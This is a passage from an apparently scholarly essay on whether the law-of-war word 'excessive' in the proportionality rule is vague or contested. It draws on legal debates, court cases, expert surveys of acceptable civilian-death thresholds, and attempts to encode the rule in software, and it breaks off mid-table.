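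The third step is also open to question. When attackers are unsure who is standing near a building, there is a fact they do not know. If "excessive" has a hidden boundary, as epistemicists believe, attackers who are unsure whether 60 deaths are excessive also do not know a fact, and they risk being wrong about it. Supervaluationists would say there is no such fact, since it is neither true nor false that 60 deaths are excessive. They could still accept Haque's practical arguments, which do not require a hidden boundary.

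Refraining in borderline cases also depends on the assumption that wrongly attacking is worse than wrongly holding back. That may well be right, but if the attack were called off, the headquarters would go on directing enemy operations that might kill soldiers and perhaps other civilians. Deciding which error is worse is itself a value judgement, so an officer who gives more weight to military advantage might reject Haque's instruction for the same reason they would approve the attack.

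Finally, the instruction works only if commanders feel some doubt. The two imaginary officers gave opposite answers about 100 deaths, and neither felt any doubt, so Haque's way of dealing with vagueness would not reduce their disagreement.

Disagreement about what is excessive matters most when it is between a commander and a subordinate. Gillard thinks that those who carry out an attack must report new facts that could affect the assessment but are not entitled to redo it on the same facts. A pilot who saw a crowd arriving at the headquarters would have to report it, but a pilot who thought 100 deaths too many would not be entitled to override the planners' judgement. Haque objects that the proportionality rule binds the pilot as well. If the expected losses are extensive and the advantage looks minor, Haque thinks the pilot must refuse unless somebody reveals a great advantage that the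 planners had kept secret. Deferring to a superior is easier to defend in borderline cases, where either answer would be reasonable. If the pilot and the planners hold conflicting standards, deferring means killing people whose deaths the pilot considers unjustified.

### Whether "incidental" is a limit

The proportionality rule applies only to *incidental* civilian harm, and for decades lawyers paid little attention to that word. Daniele (2024), in *Incidentality of the civilian harm in international humanitarian law*, treats incidentality as the main dividing line between the proportionality rule and the principle of distinction. Daniele's best-known example is the bombing of a residential tower full of civilians because an enemy unit is in the basement. Daniele argues that the residents' deaths are the main effect of the attack and so are not incidental. This makes the attack indiscriminate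 and unlawful, without any need to weigh the deaths against the military advantage.

Sari (2026), in *What We Are Really Arguing About*, calls Daniele's interpretation a radical re-reading of the law. For Sari, harm is incidental if the attackers directed the attack at a military objective and did not desire the harm, however many people it affects. The size of the harm matters at the next stage, when the attackers ask whether it is excessive. Sari also warns that Daniele's reading would outlaw much ordinary fighting. For example, gunners often find the range of a target by firing a few shells and correcting their aim, and some of those shells may land among civilians before any hits the target. Sari thinks armies would ignore a law that forbade this, so it would protect no one.

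Daniele (2026), in *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part II*, concludes that there must be some upper limit on the harm that can count as incidental. Passages in two international judgments support this. The Galić judges said that some apparently disproportionate attacks may justify inferring that civilians were the real object of attack. Judges at the International Criminal Court said something similar in the case of Germain Katanga about damage "so great" that the attacker seems to have meant to cause it. Daniele adds that a test based on desire would let attackers excuse a massacre by saying they hadn't wanted it. Sari replies that courts can infer what attackers wanted from what they did, above all from whether they took precautions. For Sari, the scale of the harm is one piece of evidence about what attackers wanted, not a limit in itself.

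Sari and Daniele have each conceded a point. Sari had defined incidental harm as "fortuitous and undesired". Daniele (2026), in *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part I*, pointed out that harm which planners must carefully predict can hardly be fortuitous, and Sari agreed. Daniele had drawn an analogy with the ban on area bombardment, which forbids treating separate military objectives in a town as a single target. Daniele now accepts that the comparison in that provision is between towns and similar concentrations of civilians, not between numbers of civilians and numbers of targets. Daniele also denies that an attack is always indiscriminate when it harms more civilians than military targets.

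Sari and Daniele agree that bombing the tower would be unlawful, or almost certainly so. Sari's reasons are that the harm would be excessive and the precautions inadequate. Their disagreement would matter more if the unit in the basement were about to do something catastrophic. Sari could then consider whether the advantage justified the deaths, but on Daniele's reading the attack would still be indiscriminate, and a larger advantage could not make it lawful.

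This dispute passes two of the tests for contestability. Each side thinks the other is mistaken about the same treaty, and defining "excessive" by a number would not settle when weighing should begin. Yet Daniele's proposal also introduces a vague limit. It applies when civilian harm is so extensive that the lawful target is merely a "fig leaf", and Daniele accepts that deciding when this is the case will take more debate. If 30 staff officers work in the headquarters and 100 civilians would die, it is unclear whether the officers are a fig leaf.

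### Whose deaths count, and for how much

A commander who knows how many people an attack will kill may still not know how much weight to give each death. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child must have a higher value than harm to an adult in the proportionality assessment, because this reflects the broader framework of humanitarian law. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people near the headquarters are children and that the staff, purely for illustration, count each child as one and a half adults. The total rises to 120. A commander with a limit of 110 would then refuse the attack, but would have approved it if everyone counted equally.

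The Protocol refers to "civilian life" without mentioning age. An opponent of considering age could insist that every civilian counts once, and point out that the rule already excludes some distinctions. Sari, for instance, says it does not allow attackers to consider citizenship or allegiance. A supporter could reply that the law gives children special protection in other ways, so ignoring age here would be odd. More information about the children would not resolve this disagreement, and neither side has to regard the case as borderline.

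The safety of the attacker's own soldiers raises a similar problem. Suppose troops could storm the headquarters on foot, which would kill 20 civilians instead of 100 but would probably cost the lives of 15 soldiers. The ICTY committee on the NATO campaign listed how much danger commanders must expose their forces to as an unresolved question. It did consider one version of the problem, because NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet for part of the 1999 campaign. The committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying beyond the reach of air defences, provided that commanders took practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilians. It thought that modern technology had allowed them to do so in the vast majority of cases.

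That finding is about identifying targets and does not settle how many soldiers a commander must risk to save 80 civilians. One officer might count the 15 soldiers' survival as part of the military advantage of bombing. Another might say that soldiers must accept some dangers rather than shift them onto bystanders. These officers could agree on every estimate, and even on a numerical limit for "excessive", and still choose different attacks.

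Legal sources lean more clearly towards counting involuntary shields, civilians whom the enemy forces to stay near a target. Suppose the enemy has locked 30 of the 100 civilians inside the headquarters. Some officers may leave these 30 out of the assessment because they hold the enemy responsible for their deaths. Haque considers this a misreading of the rule and cites it as an example of why soldiers should not always trust their superiors' judgement. In *Galić*, the ICTY judges held that attackers must respect proportionality even if the other side fails to move civilians away from military objectives. The NATO committee likewise said that civilians near a target must count even if the enemy should have removed them. Neither statement is specifically about forced shields, but it would be strange if civilians lost protection because the enemy had treated them worse.

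### Two legal cultures

Many of these disputes have the same two sides. In *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, Luban (2013) attributes this to a division between military lawyers and humanitarian lawyers. Military lawyers start from military necessity. They assume that states take war seriously and would never have agreed to give up the means of winning, so they conclude that any reading of the law that makes fighting nearly impossible must be wrong. Humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and the interests of people who want to go about their lives without being killed, and they make exceptions for military necessity reluctantly.

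The two groups can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Additional Protocol I contains detailed protections for civilians in wars between states, but Additional Protocol II, which covers some civil wars, does not. In 2001 states extended a different treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to civil wars. In its study of customary law, the ICRC took this as a sign that states increasingly wanted the same limits in both kinds of war. Luban says a military lawyer would note that states amended the weapons treaty but not the Protocols, which suggests that they did not want the same limits.

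They also differ over how far outsiders should question a commander's judgement. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because his forces had shelled a flat where they believed an enemy leader, Milan Martić, was staying. They fired twelve shells from about 25 kilometres away, and the artillery officer admitted that the chance of hitting Martić was very slight. The trial judges accepted that the shelling could disrupt Martić's ability to command but found the risk to civilians excessive. According to Luban, military lawyers thought it outrageous for judges to reweigh such a decision. The appeal judges reversed the conviction in 2012 and said the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings on the resulting damage and casualties.

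Luban calls the disagreement "practical indeterminacy". There may be a right answer in theory, but neither group can persuade the other because each rejects the other's starting assumptions. This is closer to Gallie's contested concepts than to disagreement about who is tall. Luban warns that the two labels are stereotypes and that some experts have worked for both armies and humanitarian organisations. He also describes the match between legal views and professional cultures as a conjecture. Luban hopes the two sides can come closer. He argues that an officer who says necessity requires a particular attack is implicitly claiming that its extra military benefit over gentler alternatives outweighs the extra harm to civilians. On this view, civilian interests are already part of military necessity.

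Lawyers often use a law's purpose to settle borderline cases, as a judge might when deciding whether to allow skateboards in a park. Haque, in *Indeterminacy in the Law of Armed Conflict*, accepts this method but notes that the purpose of the law of armed conflict is "the subject of deep disagreement". Haque thinks the law exists to protect people and objects as far as practically possible without making other rules that authorise force pointless, not to balance humanity against military necessity. Sari sees it as a compromise between protecting civilians and leaving armies able to win. If 60 deaths at the headquarters is a borderline case, Haque's view favours holding fire, while Sari's gives the commander more room to attack. Appealing to purpose can therefore turn a question about a vague word into a dispute over values.

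Suppose states agreed to define more than 50 expected civilian deaths as excessive for a headquarters of this kind. Most of the hesitation over figures between 40 and 80 would disappear. Military and humanitarian lawyers might still disagree about whether 50 was the right number, even though both would have to follow it. They would also have to decide whether a child counts as one death, whether risks to soldiers can raise the limit, and whether some attacks expected to kill fewer than 50 people are indiscriminate anyway.

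States could write answers to these questions into the treaty, but first they would have to agree on them. Most of the questions also concern other parts of the rule, such as "incidental" and "civilian life", so they are better evidence that the whole rule is contested than that "excessive" is. The most direct evidence about "excessive" is the NATO committee's prediction and Luban's account of military lawyers, who take for granted that observers will weigh the same advantage differently.

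### What the courts have decided

Courts could in principle make "excessive" more precise one case at a time. The best-known judicial test, from *Galić*, is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected "excessive civilian casualties". This test is useful for factual doubt, because judges can compare what the attackers knew with what they should have found out. It is much less useful for evaluative doubt, because it contains the word that needs explaining. Some later documents refer to a reasonable commander instead of a reasonable person, which may matter if Luban is right about the two cultures.

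The *Galić* judges applied the test to shells that hit a football match in a Sarajevo car park. About 200 people were there, and witnesses estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of the players and spectators were soldiers. The judges found that anyone would clearly expect an attack on such a crowd to cause excessive civilian casualties. But they found it unclear whether the attackers knew that any soldiers were present. Gillard points out that without a military target there was no military advantage to weigh against the civilian harm, so the attack was unlawful regardless of proportionality.

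Other findings of excess have been equally hard to use. Trial judges in the Jadranko Prlić case decided that Croatian forces had acted disproportionately when they destroyed the Old Bridge in Mostar. Bosnian troops needed the bridge for combat, but civilians depended on it for food and medicine, and it had great symbolic value. The appeal judges overturned the finding in 2017, reasoning that destroying a military objective could not be the crime of wanton destruction. They did not say whether the trial judges had weighed the harm correctly. In several other cases, according to Gillard, judges called an attack disproportionate without explaining how they reached that conclusion.

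A German prosecutor's decision from 2010 is closer to the headquarters example. NATO aircraft had dropped two 500-pound bombs on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen in Afghanistan. The prosecutor thought the strike would prevent the Taliban from using the fuel or turning the tankers into bombs, and would disrupt their regional command, because a senior commander was present. The prosecutor said the strike would not have been disproportionate even if the attackers had expected to kill several dozen civilians. In 2005, the Israeli High Court had said that shooting a sniper on a porch could be lawful even if a neighbour was hurt, but that bombing the building and harming scores of residents and passers-by would not be. The two statements are compatible, since a senior commander and two tankers are more valuable military targets than one sniper. Nobody can tell from them whether the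 German prosecutor and the Israeli judges would have agreed about 100 deaths at a headquarters.

The NATO campaign never went to trial. The ICTY committee estimated that about 500 civilians had died in a campaign that included 10,484 strike sorties. Amnesty International (2000) reported that the committee advised the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, not to open a criminal investigation, and that she agreed. In a passage quoted by WSWS (2000), a socialist news site, the committee explained that in all cases either "the law is not sufficiently clear" or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence against the accused. Here the committee combined evaluative and factual doubt without saying which applied to which incident. Amnesty complained that the committee had not explained what difficulties it expected in gathering evidence.

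In 2018, Gillard could find very few proceedings anywhere that had addressed the rule, and none that gave meaningful guidance on "excessive". These were criminal cases, in which judges had to decide whether the harm was *clearly* excessive, so they had little reason to say where the ordinary limit lies. The scarcity of convictions is therefore weak evidence either that armies usually comply or that the word is too vague to apply.

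Luban argues that the law of war takes its practical meaning mainly from lawyers' advice to commanders, not from court judgments. That advice is usually confidential. Gillard tried to find out which real attacks armed forces consider proportionate, but the information was often classified. Policy also makes it harder to tell what armies consider lawful, because they often set themselves stricter limits than the law does. For example, a commander who refuses an attack expected to kill five civilians may still think it lawful.

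Scholars write about disputed cases, such as the tower block and the human shield, but not about the hundreds of attacks that every lawyer in the room approved or rejected without argument. We therefore cannot work out from the literature how often commanders face a borderline case, a clash of values, or mere uncertainty about the facts. Even a complete list of approved and refused attacks would not be enough, because it would not show whether the commander's lawyer agreed with an approval, hesitated, or argued against it and lost.

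## Experiments on how experts apply the rule

Researchers can avoid the problem of military secrecy by asking many people to judge an invented attack. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 1,483 people: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) had already presented the full tables in Hebrew. An army or a court might ask academics and officers like these for advice. About 70 per cent of the academics considered themselves qualified to join an official investigation, and the officers had served for 17 years on average.

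### The headquarters and the air base

Every participant read about two possible attacks in the same imaginary war. State B has invaded State A without justification, and in two weeks of fighting both sides have lost many soldiers and civilians. One target for State A is State B's main headquarters, which stands next to a densely populated area. Destroying it would considerably damage State B's ability to run the war. The other target is a fairly small air base, also close to civilians. State B has two more bases, so destroying this one would only reduce its air strikes in the area. The descriptions made clear that State A could not gain the same advantage in a less harmful way.

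The researchers first asked whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. For the headquarters, 97 per cent of officers and 91 per cent of academics said yes, but only 74 per cent of the public did. Those who said yes then chose one of four answers about civilian deaths: that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, that it was permissible at almost any number of civilian deaths, that it was permissible up to a number of deaths that they specified, or that they could not give a reasoned answer. The number in the third answer is a threshold, the highest death toll that the participant would accept for that target.

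Some participants received a different version, which first said that the attack would kill about 30 civilians and asked whether it was permissible, then asked about other death tolls. Psychologists call such a figure an anchor, because people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The researchers also varied the order of the two targets and whether the attack was still to come or had already happened.

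No measurement can establish the correct threshold, so Statman and colleagues assessed the reliability of the answers in three ways. *Agreement* was how close the answers within a group were for the same target. *Sensitivity* was whether people accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. *Resistance to bias* was whether their answers stayed the same when the anchor, order or timing changed. The researchers considered agreement the most important of the three, but they did not consider it sufficient, because experts can all agree on a mistake.

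### What the participants answered

The academics and officers understood the rule in outline. Most gave a specific limit rather than answering "no deaths" or "almost any number", whereas the public divided fairly evenly among the three answers. The experts were also sensitive to the target's value, on average setting higher thresholds for the headquarters than for the air base. The public did not reliably show this difference.

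But the experts did not agree on a number. In the table, the "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Middle half | Answers | Air base: median | Middle half | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 66 | 50 | 15 to 100 | 69 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 99 | 50 | 20 to 100 | 99 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 196 | 40 | 12 to 100 | 160 |

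The averages are much less informative than the medians because a few people gave enormous numbers. The officers' average for the headquarters was 11,448 deaths, and a single answer of one million would account for most of that.

The median academic would accept an attack on the headquarters that was expected to kill 100 civilians, but the median officer would not. Each group was also divided. A quarter of the academics who gave a number would have accepted no more than 50 deaths, and a quarter of the officers would have accepted 200 or more. A commander who consulted three officers about the attack expected to kill 100 could easily find that they disagreed.

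The officers' median also hides a difference between the two armies. To compare how widely answers varied within each group, Statman and colleagues divided the range of the middle half of the group's answers by its median, and suggested that a reliable group should score no more than 1. No group met this standard on both targets. For the headquarters, the scores ran from 1.15 for non-American academics to 5.43 for American officers. The middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, so their median was about 175. The median for both armies together was 50, so the Israeli median cannot have been higher than that. The median American officer would therefore accept the 100 deaths but the median Israeli officer would not, although both armies teach the same requirement. Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers, and neither did academic discipline to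 the academics'.

The researchers attribute part of the Americans' disagreement to the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that people become less sensitive to differences between quantities as the quantities grow. Answers therefore tend to vary more in groups that name higher numbers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the officers' median was the same for both targets, yet the middle half of their answers covered a range about twice as wide for the headquarters as for the air base. They may have found it harder to agree on what destroying a headquarters would achieve.

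The evidence of bias is weaker. Academics and members of the public tended to give lower thresholds after seeing the figure of 30, and higher ones when the attack had already happened. The order of the targets also seemed to affect the academics. Officers showed no clear sign of any of these effects. But by the researchers' estimates, none of the effects was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in any group.

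A more serious limitation is that few experts gave a number. For the headquarters, only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers did. The others rejected the target, chose an extreme answer or said they could not give a reasoned one. If the people who hesitated most tended not to give a number, the table leaves out much of the evidence of vagueness. It also leaves out everyone who would accept no civilian deaths, and their position is the clearest example of a rival standard.

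### Three explanations for one table

The Hebrew report includes a reply by the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer, who attributes part of the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, people's moral intuitions and their different estimates of the military advantage. The intuitions range from rejecting any killing of civilians to accepting any number of deaths if the advantage justifies it. The second and third causes correspond to contestability and factual doubt.

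The third cause is especially plausible because the researchers told participants that nobody could predict exactly how destroying the headquarters would affect the outcome of the war or the number of lives lost on State A's side. One officer might have imagined a few days of confusion and another the collapse of the invasion, in which case they named thresholds for two different attacks.

A single answer from each person cannot show which cause is at work. Suppose that half of a group gives a threshold of 50 and the other half gives 200. For simplicity, suppose also that the only military advantage is the number of lives the attack saves by shortening the war. A person's threshold is then

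threshold = weight × advantage,

where the weight is the number of civilian deaths the person accepts for each life saved.

The researchers could see the same answers, half of them 50 deaths and half 200, in three different situations. In the first, everyone has a weight of 1, but half expect the attack to save 50 lives and half expect it to save 200, so they disagree only about the facts. In the second, everyone expects it to save 100 lives, but half have a weight of 0.5 and half a weight of 2, so they have rival standards. In the third, everyone expects it to save 100 lives and is unsure whether a death toll between 50 and 200 would be proportionate. Because the form has space for only one number, half write down the bottom of that range and half the top.

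The general point can be put in statistical terms. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log threshold = log weight + log advantage + wavering,

where "wavering" stands for whatever makes the same person answer differently on different days. If the three parts vary independently, the variance of the answers is the sum of their variances. One round of questions measures only the total.

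Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing weight as a coefficient by which to multiply the military value. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an English account of the project. This describes the results fairly, but the experiment could not show that the experts had different coefficients, because they might have multiplied the same one by different military values.

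Kremnitzer's suggestions for improving decisions address different causes of disagreement. He recommends describing the expected advantage as concretely as possible, preferably in lives saved, which should reduce differences in people's estimates. He would also have states adopt a stricter reading of the rule, under which the advantage must significantly outweigh the harm. This would lower the limit on harm, but "significantly" is also vague. He suggests mock trials too, which could supply the worked examples that real courts have not. To address differences in values, he suggests that commanders ask how many of their own civilians they would accept an enemy killing for a similar advantage. A commander who would accept 100 deaths in an enemy town but only 10 at home would at least have to explain the difference. Two commanders could still each pass this test with different numbers.

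### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could separate the three causes by asking the same experts more questions. One group would read a description like the original, which leaves the advantage open. Another would be told that the attack will certainly cut the enemy's communications for three days and that this will save 100 lives. If the second group's thresholds were much closer together than the first group's, differing estimates of the advantage would explain much of the original disagreement.

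Both groups would then judge a series of death tolls, such as 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, in random order, as "acceptable", "excessive" or "could go either way". If most people in the second group answered "could go either way" across a wide range that included 100, vagueness would be a good explanation of their disagreement about 100. It would be a poor explanation if these ranges were narrow and far apart, like those of the two imaginary officers.

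A few weeks later, the researchers would repeat the questions, mixed with new ones to make it harder for participants to answer from memory. Differences between participants that remained after accounting for inconsistency in each person's answers might reflect rival standards.

Differences between experts' answers might also reflect habit. Two officers could find the same cases doubtful, but one might always resolve the doubt by attacking and the other by holding fire. The researchers should therefore show each participant an opposite answer and the reasons for it, ask whether the person who gave it was mistaken or had only settled a doubtful case differently, and let participants revise their own answers.

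This design would require experts to answer dozens of questions twice, although many were unwilling or unable to give even one number. It would also be unrealistic, because a real commander never knows that an attack will save exactly 100 lives. Converting some advantages into lives saved, such as holding a bridge for a week, would require another disputed judgement. But exact figures would still be useful, because they would prevent participants from inventing their own facts.

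*What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a survey that used part of this method. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked the American public about military strikes, separately varying the expected civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon. Participants preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians even when these were less likely to succeed. Because the description specified the chance of success, the researchers could separate the effect of civilian deaths from the effect of the expected gain. The same technique would work with officers and lawyers.

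### Political views and targeted killings

An earlier experiment gives some evidence about values. For *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) recruited 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them postgraduate law students and half working lawyers. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each version paired one of four descriptions of the plan's goal with one of four descriptions of the danger to people's rights. Participants judged whether the balance between the plan's advantage and its harm was adequate, and answered other questions that Israel's Supreme Court requires in such cases.

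The experts were 20 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate if its purpose was to prevent an attack rather than punish a past one. Moving the suspects' car out of an urban area, where it endangered fewer bystanders, added 24 points. But learning that the terrorist attack would be severe had no detectable effect, which is odd because severity should affect the value of preventing it. Each expert saw only one version, whereas participants in the later experiment saw the headquarters and the air base side by side, which may have made it easier to respond to a difference in military value.

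Political views also mattered. With the other measured factors held constant, participants on the hawkish right had a 91 per cent chance of calling a plan proportionate, compared with 78 per cent for those in the centre and 52 per cent for those on the dovish left. Yet Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. Moving the car made both groups more willing to approve the plan, but hawks were more willing to begin with.

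The researchers regard this as evidence that the test is vague enough to let "legally irrelevant preferences" affect the result. Vagueness may well make this possible, but it does not explain why hawks and doves tend to lean in opposite directions. Different values would explain that, as would different beliefs about whether targeted killings work, since the plan's description could not settle every fact. Some of these preferences are also probably relevant. If the law requires people to weigh lives against military gain without specifying how much each counts, they have to decide that themselves.

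Breaking the decision into steps did not reduce the influence of the experts' politics, which was if anything slightly stronger. The experts were, however, less likely to approve a plan if it had to pass all four tests, which also covered the worthiness of its goal and the availability of less harmful means. A decision aid that took officers through a similar checklist might make them more cautious without making them agree with each other.

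These results come from one country and one kind of operation, and the researchers could not assign people to political groups at random, but newer experiments found similar results. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes a series of experiments in which people on the left and right disagreed about acceptable civilian deaths. They still disagreed in a study during the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas war in late 2023. In the final experiment, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their own political group either strongly opposed civilian casualties or largely accepted them. This changed what participants believed about their group but not their own judgements.

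People who are unsure how to use a word often move towards their peers' views, and participants who were merely unsure where to draw a line might be expected to do the same. They did not, which suggests that they were expressing convictions. But they saw only data about their peers' opinions, and an opponent's arguments might have moved them more.

### Lawyers on the decision to go to war

Interviews can show how lawyers reason, which a single number cannot. In *Competing Strategic Cultures of Law*, Selvadurai (2022) used interviews and a survey to examine how international lawyers based in Britain disagree about when a state may resort to force. His book deliberately leaves out the rules on attacks, which are a different body of law. The findings don't show what these lawyers would say about the headquarters, but they are relevant to whether legal disagreements follow people's wider beliefs.

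Selvadurai contacted 79 lawyers, of whom 31 took part. He interviewed 30 and surveyed 23, according to *Investigating Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty*, the book's introduction. They included scholars, practising lawyers and former government lawyers. He chose them for their expertise and influence, not at random, so the results do not measure how common each opinion is. He also analysed legal writings, government statements and judges' opinions.

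The lawyers' views on the legality of force broadly matched their views on politics and ethics. Those who thought force usually does more harm than good tended to read the law restrictively, while those who thought it could often prevent greater harm tended to read it more permissively. The two groups also favoured different methods of interpretation. Another chapter, *Competing Interpretive Cultures of War* (2022), places them on a continuum between "formalists", who emphasise the wording of the United Nations Charter, and "dynamists", who give more weight to its wider purposes and to later changes in the law. It adds that lawyers on each side sometimes used the other side's methods.

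This resembles Luban's division between military and humanitarian lawyers, but Selvadurai found that lawyers' beliefs did not fully determine their legal opinions. Most of those sympathetic to intervention accepted some legal prohibitions that they thought politically or ethically wrong. Most of those opposed to it accepted some legal justifications for force that they condemned, so the law evidently constrained both groups.

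In *Uncertainty about Law in the Jus Ad Bellum* (2022), Selvadurai also found vagueness. The lawyers' answers about disputed grounds for war, such as humanitarian intervention and self-defence against an attack that has not yet happened, fitted a continuum between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful force. The two explanations are compatible, because a lawyer may be unsure about some wars and still read the law as a whole more permissively than a colleague does.

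### Judging an attack by its result

Some disagreements arise because people misapply the proportionality rule. The rule concerns the harm that attackers expected, but it is hard to ignore what happened afterwards. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested how far knowing the outcome affects people's judgements. Furze (2019), in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, explains that participants considered three imaginary attacks, one of them based on the bombing of the stolen fuel tankers in Afghanistan. Everyone received the same information about what the commander knew, but some learned that civilians had died and others that none had.

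The participants were Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without combat experience. All four groups showed outcome bias, tending to call the same decision lawful if it turned out well and unlawful if it turned out badly. Israeli students with combat experience showed the least bias, and the Australian officers also showed relatively little. Broude and Levy cautiously conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to this bias than legal experts.

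Suppose two investigators examine the attack on the headquarters, which the staff expected to kill 100 civilians. One has heard that the street was empty, and the other has seen photographs of the dead. They may reach opposite conclusions about whether the decision was excessive, even if they have the same standard and understand "excessive" in the same way. Neither vagueness nor contestability would explain this kind of disagreement, and investigators could reduce it by judging the decision before they learn the outcome.

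In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, by contrast, people tended to accept more deaths when the attack was in the past. This is probably because participants who read the past version were also told that the attack had destroyed its target, and this success may have influenced them more than the 30 deaths did.

Combat experience seems to help people disregard the outcome when judging a decision, but it did not bring the officers' thresholds closer together. People can learn from experience that a good decision may end badly, but it is less clear how they could learn from it how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a headquarters.

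### Procedure or character instead of a number

The legal scholar Amichai Cohen, whose reply also appears in the Hebrew report, thinks the researchers looked for the wrong thing. He argues that the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care and was never meant to supply a number. On his reading, commanders must take the usual precautions, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the effects on civilians, and investigate afterwards. He cites the record of the international criminal courts. In the few cases where they convicted someone of breaking the rule, the accused had failed to take precautions, and no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

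Cohen's approach has a practical advantage, because an investigator can check whether staff looked at recent surveillance footage more easily than whether 100 deaths were too many. But careful procedure cannot replace judging whether the expected deaths are excessive. The commander in the headquarters example has already taken every feasible precaution, and 100 deaths are still expected. If those precautions were enough to make the attack lawful, they would also be enough if 10,000 deaths were expected. Commanders who planned carefully could then lawfully bomb the fuel tanker in the crowded city.

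Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman also reject the conclusion that armies should abandon the rule. They argue that experts can still recognise blatant excess, and that thinking about civilian deaths may correct soldiers' tendency to use force too readily. The first claim is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Experts usually rejected "almost any cost" as an answer, but this does not show that they would agree about particular extreme attacks.

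The two researchers consider a policy of holding fire in doubtful cases, but suggest that it may suit only conflicts that do not threaten a state's existence. In a war for survival, states would have to judge as best they could. In the experiment, experts disagreed about an attack on the headquarters expected to kill 50 civilians, and also about one expected to kill 200. If such disagreement makes an attack doubtful, the policy would forbid both. A commander who followed it would in effect adopt the threshold of the strictest experts.

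De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan later argued in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) that the experts' wide disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. They proposed viewing the requirement through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. Someone assessing an attack this way might ask whether the commander took the civilians' lives seriously and was honest about the value of the target. It is reasonable to demand both of anyone who orders an attack. But an officer who would stop at 10 deaths and one who would accept 150 may be equally honest and equally troubled by the decision, so a programmer could not tell from their virtues which threshold to use.

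## Attempts to write the rule as a formula or program

Neither the experts' answers nor their characters give a programmer a threshold, but it is easy to write down where the threshold belongs. In the simplest encoding of the proportionality rule, an attack passes if

D ≤ w × A,

where D is the number of civilian deaths the staff expect, A is the military advantage they anticipate, and w is the weight, in deaths per unit of advantage. As before, the threshold is the weight times the advantage.

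Suppose the staff measure advantage by the number of days the enemy cannot coordinate its forces, and estimate that destroying the headquarters would gain five days. With a weight of 20 deaths per day, the threshold is 100 deaths, so the attack expected to kill 100 civilians just passes. With a weight of 10, the threshold drops to 50 and the same attack fails.

The three letters correspond to the three tasks the rule sets. D requires an estimate of harm. A requires a prediction about the enemy and a unit that suits every target. If the next target is a bridge, somebody has to decide how many days of confusion the bridge is worth. The program only compares two numbers. Whoever chose w had already made the judgement of excess by deciding how many civilian deaths a day of enemy confusion can justify.

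The formula also makes ten days worth exactly twice as many lives as five, although an officer might think the first day matters most. It counts only deaths, whereas the rule also covers injuries and damage to property, and including these would require more weights. Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, asks whether maiming five people or making twenty families homeless is better than killing one person. He thinks it would be a mark of insanity to accept making seven families homeless to save one life but refuse to make eight homeless. A program that combined these harms into one number would need this kind of cut-off.

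### The headquarters, worked twice

Suppose first that "excessive" is merely vague. Everyone who will use the program agrees that the weight is between 22 and 28 deaths per day, but nobody can narrow it further. The threshold for the headquarters is then between 110 and 140 deaths. The programmer can make the program allow attacks below this range, refuse those above it, and refer those inside it to a person. It would allow the attack if the staff expect 100 deaths, refuse it if they expect 200, and refer it if they expect 125.

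This is a reasonable design. The ends of the range are more precise than anyone's judgement, but few users would call it a serious mistake either to allow or to refer an attack expected to kill 109 people, because it is so close to the doubtful cases. A weapon that has lost contact with its operators cannot refer doubtful cases to them, so it needs a default. If the programmer followed Haque's rule of holding fire in doubtful cases, the threshold would in practice be 110.

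Now suppose that the users disagree about the weight. One party sets it at 10 and the other at 25, so their thresholds are 50 and 125 deaths. These were the median answers of the officers and the academics in the experiment by Statman and colleagues. If the attack would kill 100 people, the first party is sure that it would be excessive, and the second is sure that it would not.

Suppose the programmer averages the thresholds to 87.5 and, as in the first case, keeps a 30-death range of doubt around that figure, from 72.5 to 102.5. The program then classifies 100 deaths as a borderline case, although neither party thinks it is one.

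Fuzzy logic can produce the same error. In the table below, 0 means "not excessive" and 1 means "excessive". For the vague threshold, the score rises evenly from 0 at 110 deaths to 1 at 140.

| Expected deaths | Vague threshold, 110 to 140 | Party with threshold 50 | Party with threshold 125 | Average of the two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
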